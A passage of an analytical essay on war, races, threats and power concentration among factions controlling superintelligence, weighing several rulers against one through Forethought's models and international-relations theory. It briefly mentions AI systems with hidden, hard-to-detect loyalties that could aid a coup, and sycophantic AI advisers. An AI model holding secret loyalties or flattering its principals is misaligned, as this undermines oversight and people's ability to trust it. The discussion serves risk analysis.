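The two sides would do better to save the 1 percent by disarming together, if each could check that the other had done so. Even a long standoff would be tolerable if they expected to develop reliable inspection within a few centuries. Winning a war, meanwhile, saves the 1 percent only as long as no new rival appears. If the victor spreads across thousands of light years, his distant colonies may stop obeying him, and he would then have to arm again.

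The resources needed for deterrence probably depend on the balance between attack and defence. If a small garrison can hold a star, m may be well below 1 percent and this motive for war is weak. If attack is easy, both sides have to devote far more resources to deterrence and both gain from striking first, so the two dangers would tend to occur together.

### One actor who could ruin everything

The losses discussed so far depend on a contest between sizable factions. It would be worse if a single small faction could destroy everything, because the others would have to worry about every ruler and every breakaway colony. The most discussed example is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a large enough bubble of the lower state would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

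Nobody knows whether this is possible. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 physicists and got 20 replies. The respondents' average estimate of the chance that our vacuum could decay at all was 45.6 percent, but their answers ranged from about zero to 95 percent. Six chose 50 percent, often just to say that they didn't know.

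They disagreed even more sharply about whether, if the decay were possible, arbitrarily advanced technology could set it off. Eleven of the 20 said there was no chance, and five put the chance at 90 percent or more. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 percent. That doesn't fit their breakdown, because those five answers alone would bring the average to at least 22.5 percent. The average also isn't very informative, because almost nobody held a view close to it.

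Four of the sceptics argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, it would already have happened somewhere in the universe's long and violent history. Those at the other end replied, in effect, that a determined civilisation can eventually do whatever physics allows. *Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics, gives a reason to doubt the sceptics' argument. Nature has tested very energetic collisions between two particles many times, but it has never produced the carefully arranged collisions of huge numbers of particles that a trigger would probably need. (The same natural collisions are good evidence that present-day particle accelerators are safe.)

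The essay puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay at about 25 percent. This combines a 10 percent chance through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, with a 16 percent chance through a still-unknown theory of quantum gravity. The Higgs route would take less than a kilojoule of energy (about a quarter of a food calorie), but it would require creating a vast number of Higgs particles in one precise pattern, and there is no known way to do that. Even making suitable particles might require an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The essay considers success very unlikely with only the resources of the solar system.

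It also calculates how much would survive if settlers did trigger decay. Because the universe is expanding, each bubble can reach only a limited region, so it destroys only part of the settled universe. If settlement spreads at the speed of light, the model implies that ten triggers would leave about 64 percent of the settled galaxies intact, a hundred would leave about 11 percent and a thousand about 1 percent. Most survivors are at the outer edge, where bubbles that start behind them never catch up. If settlement is slow enough for the bubbles to overtake it, almost nothing survives once triggers are common.

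This gives factions another reason to hurry. A faction that feared what its neighbours might do could protect itself by staying ahead of them, though this would lead to the wasteful race described above.

Few rulers would want to destroy everything, but some might threaten to. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about the survey, suggests that someone might pursue the technology for defence or supremacy, and compares it to Project Sundial, the physicist Edward Teller's plan for an enormous nuclear bomb. A small faction could use such a device to deter conquest, much as North Korea uses its nuclear weapons. Forethought considers a more aggressive use, in which a ruthless or reckless ruler demands concessions from everyone else. The ruler would die too, so others might not believe the threat unless he seemed mad or had handed the decision to a machine.

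Forethought nevertheless thinks it rather unlikely that a single bad actor could destroy a great deal of value. In the most plausible scenario it can think of, powerful actors have spread out across space, and one of them prepares the destruction in secret until it is too late for the others to intervene. Forethought expects the others to anticipate this. They could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without verifiable commitments.

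This seems a good answer if the technology needs more than the resources of the solar system, because the factions would then have time to negotiate while they were still close together. But the commitments would have to bind distant colonies for as long as they lasted, including any that later broke away. The factions would also have to make them before the first launch, which a race would prevent. Greenblatt is more worried than Forethought because he thinks vacuum decay might allow actors with few resources to destroy everything unless there was policing everywhere.

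### Threats that someone carries out

Destroying the universe would leave a future worth nothing. A future could be worse than that if it contained enough of what people most want to avoid, and some rulers might create such things on purpose to pressure others.

In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, Alice uses them for things he thinks are worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably rather that Alice had never existed. The same method would work on any ruler with strong moral concerns, and the more the ruler cares, the more he can be made to give up.

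In Fearon's terms, Alice has raised Bob's cost of conflict. This widens the bargaining range, but only by adding deals that are worse for Bob.

Carrying out the threat after Bob has refused would normally gain Alice nothing, so he might think she is bluffing. Advanced AI could make such threats credible. MacAskill expects that some groups may be able to change their own values or bind themselves so that they would carry out their threats. If both sides did this, or if Bob had bound himself never to give in, bargaining could fail in the way DiGiovanni describes, and someone would create the suffering even though neither side wanted that outcome.

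Carrying out threats can do great harm even if it uses few resources. Suppose rulers spend 99 percent of all resources on good things and 1 percent on carrying out threats. If a unit of resources spent on threats does as much harm as an ordinary unit does good, the future's value falls only from 100 to 98. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the total harm is 100 and the total good is 99, so the future is slightly worse than nothing.

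The harm could be that large if suffering matters much more than happiness, as some moral views hold, or if terrible things take fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. Someone who believes neither can worry less about small threats, but threats that used up a large part of all resources would still ruin the future.

Forethought gives no estimate of how likely any of this is. It says it has not looked into the question closely and that little public writing exists, partly because learning about such threats can make people more likely to use them. MacAskill writes in his summary that if nobody prevents these threats, the future could easily lose much of its value or end up worse than nothing. He judges the expected value of the future to be comfortably above 1 percent of the best possible, but this sets aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale, so anyone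 who takes that risk seriously should probably start from a lower figure.

The threats could do damage even if nobody carried one out. Forethought points out that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to those who are willing. A law against such threats would help, but the rulers who benefit from them would have to accept it, and Forethought isn't sure they would, or that the law would last.

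## One ruler or several: does the risk of war cancel the benefit?

A world with a single ruler would have no rival factions to fight each other, so it would avoid most of the wars, races and threats described so far. It would also lose the plurality benefit. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the benefit compares with the expected damage from war, and on how one person would come to rule alone.

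### What several rulers could add

In an April 2026 essay on moral diversity, Forethought estimates that roughly 10,000 to a million people should share control over the future if the only aim is to make that future as good as possible. It calls these people powerholders and assumes that they differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen people alive today.

One of its models concerns rare people with excellent values, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas. They want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. Most other powerholders are easygoing and care about the Milky Way but not much beyond it. A few are rivals, who want the distant galaxies for something incompatible, such as leaving them untouched or filling them with copies of themselves. After superintelligence arrives, the powerholders buy space at auction. The easygoing majority bids up prices nearby, and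 the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap remainder. The value of the future, as a fraction of the maximum, is the bodhisattvas' share of that remainder, B/(B + R), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

A single powerholder will probably not be a bodhisattva, and each additional powerholder is another chance to include one. Once the group is large enough to include both bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more people doesn't change the expected value. If each type makes up one person in 10,000, the expected value levels off at half the maximum.

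Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are, so Forethought multiplies three guesses: 0.1 to 50 percent of people would be committed enough to doing good with most of their resources, 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 percent of those would start from the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Because the range is so wide, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds about the same expected value, up to somewhere between 100,000 and a million powerholders. The gains stop sooner if rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas.

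A second model covers a world in which many people want the distant galaxies, each for a private purpose. They may do better by pooling resources for something they all value a little. Suppose a unit of resources is worth 1 to a person if he spends it on his own project and m if anyone spends it on the shared one. If N people each contribute a unit, each gives up 1 and gains Nm, so everyone comes out ahead once N exceeds 1/m. With m at 0.11, ten people are enough. Forethought thinks m could plausibly be as low as one in a million, so in this model too, adding powerholders could bring gains until there are about a million of them.

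Smaller groups can spoil such a deal by making one of their own. Imagine that these people also value their own nation's glory at 0.8. Ten people from ten countries would fund the shared project, which is worth 1.1 to each of them. Ten people from five countries would do better to pair off with their compatriots, since national glory would then be worth 1.6 to each. (Forethought's own example has twenty people from ten countries, but twenty people would get 2.2 each from the shared project and should stick with it.)

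Forethought expects most of the gain from better reflection to come from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one, if they talk to each other and don't surround themselves with friends and sycophantic AI systems. A larger group might include someone who holds a rare but important moral view and can develop it with the help of superintelligence. But one curious powerholder could explore such views for everybody by having an AI argue for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, so having more than 10,000 powerholders would add little.

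Forethought weighs these gains against the danger of including a destroyer, someone who would ruin everything if he could. It makes a "wild guess" that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people is a destroyer. A group of 10,000 would then have between a 0.01 and a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Adding destroyers to the model of bodhisattvas and rivals lowers the best group size to about 10,000.

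Forethought warns that all these figures are very sensitive to its guesses. It thinks the best number is probably higher than its models suggest, partly because they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it.

### The wars that the models leave out

In Forethought's models, the only dangerous people are those who want destruction or are reckless enough to risk it. The models omit wars that result from failed bargains, such as a preventive strike on a rival's AI project, even though these can happen without any such people. The omission matters a great deal for small groups. By Forethought's guesses, a group of three rulers would include a destroyer at most 0.03 percent of the time, but the chance that three armed factions eventually fight each other is surely much higher.

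Most of Forethought's 10,000 powerholders would also presumably own resources and influence decisions without commanding an army, so there would be fewer factions than powerholders. If all 10,000 could make war independently, there would be about 50 million pairs of possible enemies, and a one-in-a-million chance of ruinous war within each pair would mean about fifty such wars on average.

A world with a few well-armed factions therefore gets little of the benefit that Forethought describes. If each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds the same value, up to a million powerholders, then going from one ruler to ten brings only a sixth of the possible gain.

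### How much war the benefit could justify

The following comparison is simple arithmetic and not part of Forethought's essay. Let V1 be the expected future value under one ruler and Vk the expected value under k rulers who stay at peace. Let w be the chance that the k rulers fight a ruinous war, and L the share of future value that the war would destroy. Several rulers are then worth Vk(1 − wL), which is more than V1 whenever

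wL < 1 − V1/Vk

If all value depends on having a bodhisattva among the rulers, and only one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one ruler gives an expected 0.01 percent of the best possible future and three give almost 0.03 percent. Three rulers are then better than one as long as wL, the expected share of value lost to war, is below about two-thirds. Even a 60 percent chance of a war that destroyed everything would be worth accepting to have three rulers instead of one.

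If any ruler would secure half of the possible value and a bodhisattva would add the other half, V1 is 0.50005 and Vk is 0.50015, so the limit on wL falls to about 0.0002. A 1 percent chance of a war that destroyed 2 percent of the future would reach that limit.

The limit falls steeply as soon as ordinary rulers achieve anything:

| Share of the best possible value that any ruler would secure | Highest acceptable wL with three rulers |
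|---|---|
| None | 67 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 15 percent |
| 1 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.02 percent |

If a full-scale nuclear war has about a 2 percent chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential, as Ord's figures could imply, then wL would be only about 2 percent even if such a war were certain to happen. That is well within the limit in the first two rows of the table but exceeds it in the others. The limit also depends on how common bodhisattvas are. If one person in ten were a bodhisattva and any ruler would secure half of the value, the limit would be about 13 percent instead of 0.02 percent.

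These figures assume that a bodhisattva can trade for nearly everything the others don't want. Without trade, the benefit disappears, and no risk of war would be worth taking. Three rulers who each kept a third of all resources would have three times the chance of including a bodhisattva, but that bodhisattva would control only a third as much, so bodhisattvas would control the same amount on average as with one ruler. Being unable to enforce promises makes both trade and peace harder, so the benefit may well be smallest where war is most likely.

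The benefit also shrinks if the rulers resemble each other. Forethought considers this an especially serious problem for small groups, since people who seize power together are likely to come from the same background, such as the staff of one AI company. The heads of rival states would probably differ more, but they might find it harder to trust each other.

Peace among several rulers has to last, and small yearly risks of war add up. If the chance of a ruinous war were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one would be about 37 percent over 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 over 10,000 years. If each such war destroyed everything, factions facing this risk would reach the limit in the last row of the table within eleven weeks and the limit in the first row after nearly 1,100 years.

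A falling risk is much less serious. If the yearly chance started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the rulers would have about an 82 percent chance of never fighting a ruinous war, however long the future lasted. Better inspection might produce such a decline, as might settling other stars if defence has the advantage there.

### What one ruler would do with the future

So it matters a great deal how good the future would be under a single ruler, and people disagree about that. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Seth Herd debates the question with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. Herd argues that most people are basically good, meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them harm. He thinks past rulers behaved badly largely because they had to compete for power and could never be safe. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and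 no rivals would be secure and could learn the truth just by asking. Herd expects that this security would make most people kinder over time.

He puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent for the individuals most likely to gain control, but says he is very unsure. He would prefer that nobody built such a system until people understood the problem better. Failing that, he thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because its members could average their wishes and so limit the influence of an exceptionally cruel member.

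He also argues that if many people instead had AI that could improve itself and invent new weapons, one of them would probably use it to attack. Preventing this would require surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power people hoped to avoid. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an earlier post by Herd, compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while their AI rapidly improves.

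cousin_it replies that subjects have usually fared worse when their rulers had more power over them. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Leopold wanted the Congo's wealth, which a ruler served by machines would not need from anyone, but the early United States did not need the Native Americans' labour either, and that did not protect them. A ruler with plenty to spare might prefer new creatures of his own design to the imperfect people he already had. He might also insist on an AI that agreed with him, and drift away from reality.

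One reader doubts that comfort improves people. He imagines a three-year-old who gets everything he asks an AI for and faces difficulty only when he requests it. A commenter on Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), calls the argument wishful thinking, arguing that someone who hurts others for a small profit is not a good person with bad incentives. Herd answers that profit would no longer matter to such a ruler, and that slightly more empathy than cruelty would be enough.

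None of the historical examples involves a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth, so they can't refute Herd, but they give him little support either. A bigger problem is that a kind ruler might still waste most of the future. A ruler who gave everyone a long and happy life and left the other galaxies empty would have done well by ordinary standards, but might have achieved almost none of the possible value in Forethought's models, where value keeps growing in proportion to resources. Even if Herd is right about how rulers would treat people, the top rows of the table might still apply.

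Competition can also lower the value of a future with several rulers, even if they never fight. cousin_it expects rulers who spend resources on ordinary people to lose ground to those who don't, so the ones who care least will win. If that made a peaceful future under several rulers worse than one under a single ruler, the limit on wL would be negative and there would be no plurality benefit to weigh against war. But cousin_it proposes spreading AI much more widely, not concentrating it. He expects defences to improve along with weapons, so that if one person creates a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can cure it. One reader objects that this is a bet that defence will beat every dangerous weapon individuals might ever be able to build. cousin_it accepts that a basement device for triggering vacuum decay might be an exception, though he thinks stronger AI systems elsewhere might anticipate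 it.

### Becoming the only ruler, and staying so

One-person rule could begin with a war. Herd came to think that the first group to control a self-improving AI would probably take drastic action to keep others from getting one, even if doing so was risky. He also expects leading projects to sabotage the ones close behind them. The only close race he finds fairly plausible is one between the United States and China, in which nuclear weapons deter sabotage. Rivals who saw someone about to take control of everything would have the strongest motive for preventive war.

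A coup might do less damage than a war. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) warns that heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects could use advanced AI to seize power, even in established democracies. They might have exclusive access to the most useful systems, or an AI workforce loyal only to them. AI systems might also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A quick coup could leave resources intact for the future, but a failed or partial one could start a civil war in which both sides had advanced weapons.

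To include these dangers, let u be the chance that the attempt to establish or keep one-person rule leads to a ruinous war, and M the share of future value that such a war would destroy. Several rulers are then better whenever

wL < 1 − (V1/Vk)(1 − uM)

In the last row of the table, a 5 percent chance of a war that destroyed half of the future's value would raise the limit from 0.02 percent to about 2.5 percent. When one ruler and several would do about equally well in peacetime, the choice depends mostly on which arrangement has the larger expected loss from war.

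The risk of war also remains after one ruler takes control. His guards or engineers might revolt, and his death might start a fight over who succeeds him. If each succession had a 1 percent chance of leading to a ruinous war, the total risk over twenty successions would be about 18 percent. Naming an heir in advance might help, but an heir with enough power to secure his position would also have enough to threaten the ruler. Herd points out that ageing has limited every ruler so far. Superintelligence might remove that limit, which would prevent wars of succession but also mean that a bad ruler would never die of old age.

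### Whether one, two or many powers keep the peace

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how the number of great powers affects the risk of war. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected war to become less frequent and less intense as the number grew. Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, explains their two main reasons. With many powers, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, so implacable hatreds are less likely. Each power must also divide its attention among several others, which slows its arms race with any one of them.

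Kenneth Waltz takes the opposite view in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). He argues that two great powers always know who threatens them, and so respond promptly when something goes wrong. With several powers, it is unclear who should deal with an aggressor, and the aggressor can hope that the others will fail to unite. Allies of similar strength also depend on each other for their safety. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956, by contrast, the United States could oppose Britain and France when they seized the Suez Canal, because its own safety didn't depend on them.

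Waltz accepts that two powers are prone to overreact to each other, but he considers this less dangerous than the miscalculations of many powers, since overreaction at worst wastes money on unnecessary arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. This fits the Cold War fairly well but could be badly wrong about AI. A government that overreacted to its rival's progress might bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and nobody could be sure that the war would stay limited. It is also hard to know how much of the Cold War peace resulted from having only two great powers, since both had second-strike capability for much of that time. Deutsch and Singer's article doesn't help here, because a note to it sets aside the effects of radical changes in weapons.

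Wayman found that both sides were partly right because "bipolar" has two meanings. It can mean that two states are much stronger than all the others, or that states of any strength form two hostile camps. In data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. Tight, hostile camps were associated with more war in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth. In the terms used above, concentrating power in two states might lower L, while ties between the camps might lower w. The worst combination would be several equal powers in two tight alliances, as in Europe during the Second World War. But these are correlations, and the data contain no nuclear war between great powers. Two nuclear-armed rivals can avoid major war for decades and still be capable of one far worse than any in the data.

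A world with one great power seems the closest precedent for a single ruler. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argues that such a world is durable and peaceful, because no other state can hope to win a contest with the leader, and the leader has reason to calm quarrels among the rest. *Unrest Assured* (Monteiro, 2011) objects that the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. Monteiro explains that weak states that defy the leader have no other great power to protect them, so they try to improve their position themselves, which is likely to bring them into conflict with the leader. If the leader withdraws from the world instead, other states may fight each other. *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?* (Terhalle, 2011) replies that a world with one great power is more peaceful than theorists predict.

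This disagreement matters less for the long-run future than it seems to. Both Wohlforth and Monteiro think that a world with one great power rules out war between great powers. The American wars that Monteiro counts, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, killed many people but came nowhere near destroying humanity's long-run prospects. However, neither side really describes a ruler with superintelligence. Monteiro's theory excludes empires and any state strong enough to control how all the others behave abroad. After 1989, several other countries still had nuclear weapons and could deter an American attack. A ruler with a decisive strategic advantage would face no such limit, so he might fight fewer wars but also have much less reason to treat anyone well.

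### What a third faction changes

Fearon's guarantee that some peaceful deal exists holds for two sides, but three factions can have no stable deal even if they have no secrets and power isn't shifting. Imagine three equally strong factions dividing $90, where any two can certainly defeat the third and a war destroys $15. If each has $30, two of them can attack the third, share the remaining $75 and gain $7.50 each. A different split only changes which pairs would gain by attacking. For peace to be stable, every pair would need to have at least $75 already, which would take $112.50 in total. An even split becomes stable only if war would destroy at least a third of the prize.

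Once the two attackers have destroyed the third faction, each will face the other alone, with nobody to help if its ally turns on it. A faction that foresees this may prefer that the third survive.

A third faction could also enforce a deal between the other two by promising to join whichever side is attacked, if both believed the promise. Wayman describes milder ways of helping, such as providing a neutral meeting place, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968, or proposing terms that neither enemy would accept from the other.

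But a third faction may gain from a war it stays out of, because both of the others end up weaker. Wayman notes that a state that feels threatened on one issue has reason to inflame another issue that divides its opponents. Covert sabotage would make this easier. If someone secretly damaged a faction's data centre, the victim would have an obvious suspect if it had only one rival, but with two it would have to guess, and the saboteur might be hoping that it blames the wrong one.

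Waltz (2000) adds that uncertainty about the strength of states multiplies as their number grows, and that the strength of a coalition is hard to estimate. If every faction takes a side, three factions can split into two camps in 3 ways, five in 15 ways and ten in 511. Even one rival's AI capabilities are hard to measure, so each additional faction would give everyone more chances to misjudge the odds.

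A third ruler may still be worth having if all value depends on having a rare bodhisattva among the rulers. Going from two rulers to three would then raise the expected value by half, which would justify an increase in wL, the expected share of value lost to war, from 10 percent to almost 40 percent. If any ruler would secure half of the possible value, adding a third would justify almost no additional risk.

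### Many powerholders with one army

Forethought's models don't require powerholders to have their own armies. A million people could own parts of space, argue about values and trade under one government, whose courts would enforce their agreements. This would provide most of the plurality benefit, and the trades would be more reliable than deals between rival factions. Herd also thinks that a small group in control of superintelligence would be much better if it followed a democratic process.

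The danger is that whoever controlled the government's forces could become the single ruler. Forethought recommends that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, increase oversight of the leading AI projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. With several suppliers, someone who secretly made one company's systems loyal to them would be less likely to gain control of the whole state. Rival states that wanted to form such a government would first have to put their separate armies under common control, and the first state to do so would be relying on the others' promise to follow.
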